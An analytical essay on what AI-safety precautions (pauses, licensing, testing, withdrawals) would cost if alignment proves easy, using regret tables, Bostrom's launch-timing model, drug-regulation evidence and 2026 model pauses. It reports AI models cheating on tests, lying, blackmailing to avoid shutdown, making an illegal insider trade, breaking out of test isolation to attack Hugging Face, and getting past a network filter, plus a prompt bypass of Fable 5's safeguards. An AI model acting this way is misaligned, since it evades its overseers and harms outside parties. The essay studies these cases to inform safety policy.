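# What early safety measures would cost if AI alignment turns out to be easy

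## What does it mean for a precaution against misaligned AI to be wasted?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Present chatbots already stray visibly from those goals, for example through flattery and dishonesty. Systems that outdo human experts would be harder to check. The AI company Anthropic explained why in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) by comparing the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's.

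Nobody knows yet how hard it will be to align very capable AI. In an *easy world*, ordinary methods and modest effort are enough. In a *hard world*, those methods fail, and advanced AI escapes human control unless developers and governments do much more. This two-way split is a simplification. Anthropic described a spectrum from very easy to impossible and divided it into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios.

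A *precaution* is a measure that somebody takes against misaligned AI before anyone knows whether the world needs it. The main candidates are:

- pauses, which halt the training or release of more capable models for a set or open-ended time;
- licensing, under which a developer needs official permission to build or sell a model;
- testing duties, which oblige a developer to look for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release;
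- limits on open models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the model so that anyone can run and alter it;
- treaties, through which states hold each other to some of these rules;
- safety research;
- public warnings that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

Every precaution has downsides, and if alignment is easy, it may bring no benefit in return. A pause delays any good the halted models would have done. Licences and tests may burden small firms more than *incumbents*, the companies that already lead when a rule takes effect. An agency with power over an industry also risks *regulatory capture*, in which the industry shapes the rules or the regulator to its own advantage. Warnings that do not come true may damage their authors' credibility, and researchers working on a problem that would have been solved without them are unavailable for other work. These downsides vary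 by precaution. Research grants don't delay new medicines, as a pause could, and public warnings don't favour incumbents, as licences may.

### Why the choice comes before the knowledge

Proof that alignment is easy or hard would settle most of these choices, but it may come too late to help. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and concluded that it should assume it may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has sufficient evidence otherwise.

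In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, explained that people can currently read what a model did, judge whether it was bad, and correct the training. Once a system's work is too complex for people to follow, they can no longer do this, and training methods that depend on it may stop working. Good behaviour before that point is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour after it.

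Institutions are also slow. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, an essay by a Harvard faculty member, finds some truth in the idea that safety will "take care of itself" because customers will pay for it. Airlines did become extremely safe, but their death rate per kilometre took about 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold, and AI might make comparable progress in a decade. Even known remedies spread slowly. Researchers found weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking data integrity, in 1996, and many systems still used it in 2020.

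A weakness of this reasoning is that if good behaviour in today's models can never count as evidence that alignment is easy, no evidence gathered before superhuman AI arrives could justify ending a precaution. "Sufficient evidence" needs a standard that could be met if alignment is easy. Much of the dispute is about how far experience with weaker systems applies to stronger ones.

### Regret, and the difference between a bad bet and an unneeded one

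*Regret* is how much worse a choice turns out, in a given world, than the best choice for that world. Suppose a government must either pause the most capable AI models for a year or let their developers go ahead. The losses in this table are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Choice | Loss in the easy world | Loss in the hard world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause for a year | 2 | 30 |
| Go ahead | 0 | 100 |

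A government that pauses in the easy world has a regret of 2, because going ahead would have been the best choice. One that goes ahead in the hard world has a regret of 70, because pausing would have been best. The best choice in either world leaves no regret, although pausing in the hard world still loses 30.

The government has to choose without knowing whether alignment is easy or hard. Let p be the probability that it is hard. Pausing then loses 2(1 − p) + 30p on average, and going ahead loses 100p, so pausing is the better bet whenever p is above 2/72, or about 3%. At p = 10%, pausing loses 4.8 on average and going ahead loses 10. There is still a 90% chance that alignment turns out to be easy, in which case the pause loses 2 units and brings no benefit. The pause would then have been unnecessary, but still a good bet given the odds. Similarly, a householder whose house never burns gets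 nothing back from fire insurance, but buying it was a mistake only if the premium was too high for the risk.

At p = 1%, the average loss is about 2.3 units with the pause and 1 without it, so the same pause is a bad bet. It is still a bad bet even if alignment turns out to be hard and the pause saves 70 units.

"Wasted" can mean that a precaution proved unnecessary or that it was foolish to take, and people often infer the second from the first. That inference is invalid, but high stakes don't make every precaution sensible either. The 3% threshold for p, the probability that alignment is hard, depends on the other numbers. If the pause causes a loss of 20 in the easy world instead of 2, it is worth choosing only when p is above 22%. If it causes a loss of 2 but only cuts the loss in the hard world from 100 to 99, p must be above two thirds. A pause that rivals ignore, or whose extra time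 nobody uses, is close to wasted in the hard world too.

Hindsight does not always show whether a precaution was wasted. Suppose a government pauses AI development for a year, researchers use the time to work on alignment, and the next models behave well. An observer would see the same result whether the pause had removed the danger or the danger had never existed.

### Who expects alignment to be easy

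The idea that alignment might be easy is older than ChatGPT. *Alignment By Default* (2020) gave roughly a 10% chance that deep learning, with more data and computing power but no special breakthrough, would lead to aligned AI. In the optimistic scenario that Anthropic described in 2023, techniques that already existed are largely enough. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. Another is Constitutional AI, which replaces much of that human rating with written principles. Anthropic listed this scenario as one of several possibilities, not as a prediction. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found it plausible that the alignment problem for the first roughly human-level systems is trivial or nonexistent, and also plausible that it is extremely hard.

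Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope went much further in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023). They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Their case has several parts:

1. Developers can inspect and change every number inside a neural network, and can rerun a test on it as often as they like. Nobody can do this to a human brain, and most people still grow up reasonably kind.
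2. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts those numbers during training, would tend to dismantle a secret plot, because the same circuitry could do something that improves performance.
3. Human values cannot be very complex, since children pick them up in a few years.
4. Each generation of controllable AI can help to control the next.

*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* replies to most of these points. A capable AI with the wrong goal could see that it needs a high score for now and would then score as well as an AI with the right goal, so nothing in gradient descent would push its goal to change. A system can also know what people want without caring about it. And weak systems' ability to oversee other weak systems is poor evidence that they can oversee one smarter than any human. Byrnes had a different objection. He expects the most powerful AI to have a design closer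 to the brain's, to which much of the essay would not apply, though he granted that many of its claims look plausible for systems trained the way language models are.

Later optimists could argue from how models behave. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, made this kind of argument in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* In a well-known test he discussed, an AI trading agent under pressure from its managers made an illegal insider trade. He thought the agent was acting like a subordinate guessing what its bosses wanted, and noted that the rate of such conduct fell close to 0% when instructions firmly forbade it and rose close to 100% when they firmly encouraged it. He also cited a 2025 experiment by Cundy and Gleave, who built a lie detector from a model's internal activity, trained the model against it, and cut the rate of lies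 from 25% to 5%.

Garriga-Alonso said he was fairly but not fully convinced, and acknowledged that today's models may just be too weak to attempt a takeover. But he argued that they are also too weak to hide such plans in their written reasoning, where nobody has found any. Hubinger draws the opposite lesson from this weakness. The misaligned behaviour researchers have caught so far was easy to catch because the models hid it badly, and models are already getting better at telling when they are being tested.

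Some people responded to the good news about alignment. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an overview from the AI news site Transformer, reports that Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. It also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress.

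### Two senses of "easy"

Alignment could turn out to be easy in two ways. Ordinary training may produce systems that do what their developers intend. Belrose, Pope and Garriga-Alonso hold views of this kind. Alternatively, careless training might produce misaligned AI, but a modest amount of research would solve the problem in time.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, described something like a quickly solved danger in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Early in 2025, models that had gone through heavy reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, cheated on programming tests and lied, and most of them would blackmail people in experiments to avoid being shut down. Anthropic made some training data to target blackmail of this kind, and Leike reported that its rate in tests fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward. Anthropic's broader measure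 of misbehaviour, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result, also improved markedly over six months.

Whether the danger was low from the start or was quickly removed by research depends on the date from which one counts. Human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research. If it turns out to be enough to align AI, the danger was low from the start for someone counting from 2023, but someone counting from before the technique existed would say that research quickly removed it.

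Whether a precaution is wasted depends on why alignment turns out to be easy. If the danger is low from the start, safety research provides no protection against catastrophe, though it may still make products better. If alignment is easy because research quickly solves the problem, cutting that research because the problem looks easy would be a blunder. In this second case, a pause might provide useful time until the solution arrives and cause needless delay afterwards.

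### A solvable problem can still go unsolved

Chris Olah, also of Anthropic, drew a chart of how hard alignment might be, with levels running from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to the unsolved P versus NP problem. Hubinger said that if developers need only train away misbehaviour they can easily detect, alignment is at the trivial or steam-engine level. He thinks Anthropic can handle that, but he fears alignment may be at the Apollo level.

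*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues against that confidence. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769 without brakes, and allegedly drove it into a wall. Inventors could learn from such mistakes because they survived them. The essay describes two ways a developer could fail even if alignment is only that hard. Methods that worked on one model might fail on its much smarter successor, which escapes before anyone can make the small changes that would fix them. Or the developer might know what to do but skip it for fear that a competitor will get there first.

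A reader of the essay objected that the story about the smarter successor assumes alignment is hard. If alignment is at the steam-engine level, methods tested on weaker models should carry over reasonably well, and developers don't have to succeed on the first try. That seems right, but the objection doesn't apply to the story about haste, which doesn't depend on a hidden technical difficulty, only on people failing to use a solution. Byrnes reached a similar view by a different argument. Even with an easy technical fix, he expects that somebody, out of greed, curiosity, or a belief that no harm can follow, will build an AI that ruthlessly pursues some goal.

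The zero in the table above therefore understates the expected loss from going ahead. The essay's author guessed, off the cuff, that the chance of extinction from misaligned AI would be 10% even if alignment were easy and the methods carried over. If that guess is right, it adds an expected loss of 10 units in the easy world, and a pause that cut the chance to 7% would prevent 3 units of loss while causing 2. One person's guess is a weak basis for policy, but the calculation shows why a precaution isn't necessarily wasted just because alignment is easy. To be wasted, it must also do nothing to reduce the risk from haste. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has written that the risk seems to depend heavily on how hard people try, as Transformer reports.

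### The evidence in late 2026

The evidence so far is mostly about milder forms of misalignment. In early 2024, Hubinger listed three routes to misalignment and estimated the chance that each would prove catastrophic. He put the chance at 5–10% for training a model only to predict text, and has since lowered it to 1–5%. He estimated 10–15% for reinforcement learning that brings out a malign character already latent in the model, and developers have met only versions of this that are easy to detect. He estimated 20–25% for training on long-running tasks that reward an AI for gathering resources and power, and in late 2025 he thought that developers had barely begun such training. Leike was more hopeful than he had ever been, but he agreed that alignment work was still "on easy mode" while people could read and understand what the models did.

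Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched in September 2026, as "low". That rating deserves some skepticism because Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it doesn't establish how later models will behave.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. The attack counts against Garriga-Alonso's view that the danger is low from the start, which relied on the observation that each new release games its tests less. It counts less against the view that developers can solve the problem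 quickly. An optimist can fairly answer that a hacking test encourages hacking, that the agents were seeking a score and not power, and that investigators could reconstruct what they had done, but the target was a real company outside the test.

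## What would be lost if the benefits of advanced AI came later?

Nobody has seen what very advanced AI can do for people, so estimates of what would be lost by getting it later have to rely on models or on delays to other technologies. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) built several models that measure the loss in years of life. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. Bostrom has long warned that it could wipe out humanity. But about 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks aligned superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery, who might die in the operation but will eventually die of the disease without it. If alignment is easy, developing superintelligence is close to safe, and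 a pause mostly prolongs the deaths from disease and ageing that it could prevent.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, counting only people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with superintelligence, everyone's yearly risk of dying would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant rate, the average person would live another 1,400 years.

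Let x be the chance that launching advanced AI kills everyone at once. Launching gives each person an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years of life, and never launching gives 40. Launching gives more years on average whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

That figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as highly as next year. If people discount the future at 3% a year, 1,400 years of life count as about 33 and 40 years count as about 18, so the acceptable risk drops to 44%. If ageing proves hard to treat and superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk drops to 33% even without discounting.

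Few people want superintelligence never to exist, so the practical dispute is about how long to wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban of unlimited length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but Bostrom notes that even they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

### The rule for when to stop waiting

In the timing model, people die at a yearly rate m0 before the launch and at a lower rate m1 after a successful one. The chance p that a launch kills everyone starts at p0, and safety work cuts it at a rate k, so that after t years p = p0 × e^(−kt). A person's expected remaining years, if the launch comes at time t, are:

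E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p) / m1

The first part is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1/m1 years the person can then expect to live.

To find the best moment, consider what a little more waiting does for someone who is still alive. Per year of waiting, that person:

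- gains one year of ordinary life;
- gains k·p/m1 years, because the launch becomes safer;
- loses m0·(1 − p)/m1 years, because of the chance of dying before the launch.

Setting the gains equal to the loss and multiplying through by m1 gives m1 + k·p = m0·(1 − p). Solving for p gives the stopping rule:

p* = (m0 − m1) / (k + m0)

Humanity should wait while p is above p* and launch when p falls to p*. The wait lasts ln(p0/p*)/k years, or zero if p0 is already below p*. This agrees with Appendix A of the paper, where Bostrom writes r instead of k and calculates it from the share of the risk that safety work removes each year.

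If m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and k = 0.5 (so the risk falls by about 39% a year), the threshold p* is about 4.6%. The best wait is then 2.9 years if the risk starts at 20%, and zero if it starts at 1%.

The appendix tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cover many more combinations. These are some of the best waits when people discount the future at 3% a year:

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
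| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch | never launch |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 29 years | 76 years |
| 10% | launch now | launch now | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| 50% | launch now | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | launch now | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only if the starting risk is high and safety progress is slow but real. If progress is fast, the danger is soon gone and a short wait is enough. Without any progress, waiting makes sense only if the plan is never to launch.

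In the table, the best length of wait depends on why alignment is easy. If the danger is low from the start, the 1% column applies and any wait is a loss. If research removes the danger quickly, the bottom row applies, and a developer facing a 20% risk should still wait 1.3 years. Someone who expects research to solve alignment quickly therefore has a reason to support a short pause.

The better life would be after superintelligence, the shorter the best wait before launch, but only up to a point. If life after superintelligence is twice as good, with the same discounting and the risk halving each year, the best wait from a starting risk of 20% falls from 2.6 years to 1.9. Even an infinitely good future would not justify launching immediately while the risk was above about 7%, because people would have a better chance of reaching that future if they let the risk fall first.

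### The price of an unnecessary three years

A government might wait three years because it believes a launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, when the true chance is 1%. With the same m0, m1 and k as before, launching at once would have given people 1,386 more years on average. Launching after three years gives them 1,299, a loss of about 87 years per person, or 6%. During the wait, 7.2% of the people alive at the start die, which is about 590 million of the world's 8.2 billion. The wait also lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone from 1% to 0.2%, which saves about 64 million lives on average.

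Launching too early is a worse mistake than waiting unnecessarily. If the risk is 20%, launching at once gives 1,120 years per person and waiting three years gives 1,244, a difference of 124 years. A government that cannot tell whether the risk is 1% or 20% should wait three years if it thinks the 20% figure has more than about a 41% chance of being right. In this model, a fixed three-year wait is worthwhile when the average estimate of the risk is above about 9%.

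The death rate in these calculations is too high. Actual deaths are about 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. A constant rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% die each year, about 205 million people. Real death rates rise steeply with age, but Bostrom's m0 is the same for everyone at all times, so it can only produce an average of 40 remaining years by having many people die early. This simplification does little harm in a choice between now and never, which depends on the average years remaining. But the loss from a delay of a few years depends on how many people die in those years, so the actual rate is a better guide.

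With m0 = 0.8%, the starting risk above which delay is justified falls from 4.6% to 1.4%. A starting risk of 1% still justifies no delay, but it is now close to the threshold. The loss from an unnecessary three-year delay at that risk falls from 87 years of life per person to 19. For a starting risk of 20%, the best delay grows from 2.9 years to 5.3.

### Would aligned AI end ageing quickly?

In Bostrom's basic model, the death rate drops on launch day. But he doubts that near-superintelligent systems would cut deaths so fast, because many new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then take more time to reach enough people.

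In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected intelligence to run into bottlenecks because experiments on living things take time, data is scarce, and people and laws slow things down. He still predicted that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He thought trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and much time to detect the benefit. The COVID-19 vaccines worked well and got through trials in months. He also considered it possible that the human lifespan would double to about 150 years, which might keep people alive until medicine could extend their lives further.

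Amodei has a commercial interest in this forecast, which is about inventions that don't exist. The table shows how much the worked example depends on it. Each row changes one assumption and leaves k at 0.5.

| Assumption | Threshold p* | Best wait from a 20% risk | Cost of an unnecessary three years at a 1% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom's figures | 4.6% | 2.9 years | 87 years of life per person |
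| Actual death rate of 0.8% before launch | 1.4% | 5.3 years | 19 years |
| Deaths fall only 20 years after launch | 4.5% | 3.0 years | 53 years |
| People gain 80 years on average (a lifespan of about 150) | 3.2% | 3.7 years | 5 years |
| People gain 20 years on average | 1.6% | 5.1 years | 1 year |

A long gap between the arrival of superintelligence and the cures it leads to hardly changes how long it is best to wait. If trials and hospitals need 20 years to deliver cures no matter when superintelligence arrives, a three-year pause still delays every cure by three years. The size of the medical gain matters far more. With an unnecessary three-year pause, the average person loses 87 years of life if superintelligence would end ageing, and one year if it would add 20 years to a normal life. Even one year each is an enormous loss across 8.2 billion people.

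These calculations also assume that medicine does not advance during a pause. A pause that covers only more capable models would let researchers keep using existing ones. Bostrom accepts that specialised AI or ordinary research might produce anti-ageing therapies before superintelligence exists. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people alive now could expect to live that long. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. Anyone who thinks it fairly likely would have reason to consider a pause less harmful than his main tables imply.

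### Whose lives count

Even among living people, the best launch date varies. With the figures of the worked example and a 20% starting risk, the best wait is less than five months for someone who expects ten more years of life and 3.7 years for someone who expects 60 more. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He adds that a society that prioritizes its worst-off members should therefore move faster.

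In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the recommendations in Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, and that it counts years of well-being but ignores what people want. He suspects that most people would think it mad to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in return for a long life. He also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. He grants that Bostrom openly limits himself to existing people, but worries that policymakers will treat a thought experiment as advice.

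The point about preferences seems strong­, because parents care whether their children's world continues.

Bostrom replies in part that such concerns roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. This reply accounts for affection between living people but not for any wish that humanity should continue.

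In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom says the risk figure can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The model therefore treats a 20% chance that everybody dies the same as the certain death of 20% of people, chosen at random. Anyone who cares at all about what comes after the present generation will think the first outcome is worse.

Bostrom himself argued for patience in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The universe could support vast numbers of people for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1% of that future. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He also noted that someone who cares only about existing people has much more reason to hurry. In the 2026 paper, he works out this second view and leaves the first for future work.

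Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, asked when launching AGI would give humanity the best chance of surviving. His rule has the same form as Bostrom's, but it uses the yearly risk of human extinction from other causes instead of people's yearly risk of dying. In his example, other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction a year and safety work cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year, so the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%.

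With the faster safety progress of the worked example (k = 0.5), Binder's threshold is 0.2%. A starting risk of 1% would then justify waiting about 3.2 years, and a risk of 20% about 9.2 years. The same three-year delay that shortens existing people's lives by 87 years each would raise humanity's chance of survival from 99.0% to about 99.5%. If the true AI risk were zero, the delay would lower that chance by about 0.3 percentage points. A short pause that proves unnecessary is therefore a small loss for people who count future generations, but it may be a large one for people who count only the living.

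### Growth models and the value of being richer

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones calculated how long a society should run a hypothetical AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a total extinction risk of about one in three. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4%.

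Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, added the possibility that an AI is well aligned at first but drifts out of alignment later, when nobody can correct it. They assumed that full automation could let the economy grow roughly as fast as computer chips have historically improved, 20 to 30% a year. In their model, a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and may prefer not to build the technology if that risk can't be eliminated. This result reverses only if well-being can rise without limit as people get richer.

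Bostrom's 97% and the near-zero tolerance in these models come from the same comparison. A gamble is worth taking if the risk is below 1 − V0/V1, where V0 is the value of the future without advanced AI and V1 is its value if all goes well. If V1 is 35 times V0, the threshold is 97%. If greater wealth makes the future only 5% better, the threshold is under 5%. Jones found that a planner tolerates far more risk when AI also makes people live longer, so much of the disagreement is about whether the main benefit is wealth or longer life. Bostrom assumed that extra years are worth less the more of them a person has, but he made this effect mild, based on surveys in health economics. Those surveys asked about lives of ordinary length, so applying them to lives of 1,400 years is a large extrapolation.

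These models are also relevant if alignment turns out to be easy. A planner who sees little value in extra wealth loses little if it arrives late. The assumption that extra wealth has little value is more plausible for people who are already comfortable than for the very poor, who could gain a lot from a few years of rapid growth.

### What delays have cost elsewhere

Researchers have measured the losses from caution about real products, mainly medicines. In 1962 the United States began to require drug companies to prove that new drugs worked, not only that they were safe. Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), used the preceding years to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. The actual number fell from about 40 a year to about 16. He concluded that patients lost more by missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones,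 and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their spending on medicines.

Comparing one country before and after a law cannot separate the law's effects from those of other changes. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), found that drug research became less productive in Britain too, though the decline was smaller, so some of the fall that Peltzman blamed on the law probably had other causes.

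*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), by Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat, compares two errors the US drug regulator can make. Approving a drug that doesn't work exposes patients to side effects for nothing, and rejecting one that does work leaves them ill. Trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of the first error. The paper uses data on the harm done by 25 deadly diseases to find the error rate that would minimise total expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, that rate was about 25%, so the usual standard is far too strict. For prostate cancer it was between 1 and 2%, so the usual standard is slightly too lax.

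The closest parallel between drug approval and AI is that the harm from waiting depends on how bad things are in the meantime. The parallel fails for the harm from moving too early. A regulator can withdraw a useless drug, and its harm is limited to the patients who took it, but an error with advanced AI could kill everyone. Neither Peltzman nor Isakov and colleagues had to weigh that risk.

Scientists engineered Golden Rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, because a lack of that vitamin blinds and kills children in poor countries. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman, in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because the rice was delayed. They also calculated that, to justify the delay, the Indian authorities would have had to believe the rice carried costs of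 at least $199 million a year.

Their estimate assumes that the rice was ready and that opposition delayed it. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, in *Disembedding Grain* (2017), argued that breeders were still struggling to produce varieties that yielded as well as ordinary rice. If so, part of the loss was not due to caution. Any future estimate of the losses from an AI pause will face the same problem, because critics will count every benefit that arrived late, including those that would have been late anyway.

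### Other dangers, and pauses that go wrong

A pause on new AI systems leaves existing dangers in place. Bostrom mentions new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones and wars over AI. Near-superintelligent AI could make some of these dangers worse, and aligned superintelligence could help prevent them. If such dangers doubled the yearly death rate in the worked example, the best wait with an initial risk of 20% would fall from 2.9 years to 1.6.

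Binder found that a government fearing for its own survival, for example in a nuclear confrontation, has more to gain from launching advanced AI than humanity as a whole does, so it will accept a higher AI risk. Publishing a safety technique that only partly reduces this risk could therefore lead such a government to launch too early, while the risk is still too high for everyone else.

The date of a pause matters as much as its length. In a fuller version of his model, Bostrom assumes that safety work speeds up once researchers have the actual system to study, with very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and then slower and slower progress. The best plan in many of these cases is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If dangerous systems can hide their faults from researchers,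 as Hubinger fears, having the real system to study may help less than Bostrom assumes.

He also tried letting the pause depend on test results. The developer starts by thinking that the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, the system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. Safe systems keep passing and launch early, usually within a year or two, so the developer avoids a long pause if alignment is easy. But such tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and the benefit disappears if decision-makers ignore the results.

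Bostrom warns that real pauses would be messier than any of these models. Among the ways he lists for one to backfire are these:

- Work continues in secret, or moves to less careful companies and less cooperative states.
- An exemption for national security shifts AI into the military, where there is less openness and perhaps less competent alignment work.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so that progress after the pause comes in a sudden and more dangerous jump.
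- Governments build a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause and keep it.
- A short pause hardens into a permanent ban.

He thinks the risks of a pause depend on who pauses. A company ahead of its rivals can use its lead for safety work, and the pause ends when a rival catches up, though he judged in early 2026 that any such lead was only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer and outlive its purpose. A strictly enforced international ban closes loopholes, but it also leaves no place where development could resume.

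In the worked example, if the starting risk is 1%, a three-year pause loses 87 years of life per person, and never launching loses more than 1,300. A 7% chance that the pause is never lifted is therefore enough to double its expected loss. If the starting risk is 20%, the three-year pause gains 124 years per person, but a chance of permanence above about 10% eliminates that gain.

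## What have pauses, withdrawals and safeguards cost so far?

Bostrom's models rely on assumptions about what a delay would cost. In 2026, AI companies and the US government delayed, paused or withdrew several advanced systems, and some of the actual costs are now visible. Some of these measures were precautions against misaligned AI. Others guarded against misuse, in which people use a model to do harm, or against the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Misuse and theft would remain dangerous even if alignment turned out to be easy, so measures against them could still be worth their cost.

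| Measure | Dates in 2026 | Trigger | Main risk | Known cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | February to June | Its own judgement that the model was too dangerous for the public | Misuse | Part of a lead of several months |
| US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June to 1 July | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | Misuse | 19 days without Fable 5 |
| Anthropic pauses some training and hacking tests | Several weeks in summer | Models broke into outside systems during tests | Misalignment, and badly isolated tests | Slower training, new features on hold |
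| OpenAI pauses some training | Two weeks in August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Misalignment | Two weeks of the affected training |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | From late September | An agent got past a network filter | Misalignment | No published figure |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Misalignment | A release planned for October |
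| Anthropic delays its next pre-training run | November to at least January | No incident | Theft and misalignment | At least six weeks |

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was released for general use with strong safeguards, while only a small group of trusted partners received Mythos 5, for defence against cyberattacks. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce restricted foreign nationals' access to both, inside and outside the United States, with immediate effect. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. The company said the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger (Fortune, 2026).

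The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many of them found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was harmless, but more than 100 cybersecurity experts also demanded that the government reverse the order (Stan 2026, *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blamed the company, saying it had refused to fix an easily solved problem.

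The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

Customers could still use Anthropic's older models during those 19 days, so they lost only Fable 5's advantages over those models. In the quarter that ended on 30 June, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and made an operating profit of $1 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). That is about $127 million of revenue a day. If the two new models would have added a tenth to that, which is a guess, the stop cost the company roughly $240 million in sales. In an early version of its prospectus, Anthropic lists the order as a risk to its reputation and warns that similar orders could follow, according to Business Standard's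 *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

To estimate the lasting damage, the forecasting company FutureSearch compared its forecasts from before and after the order in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). It still expected Anthropic to be earning at a rate of about $93 billion a year by May 2027. The low end of its range for the company's stock market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the government lifted the order. Its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November 2026, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had thought most likely.

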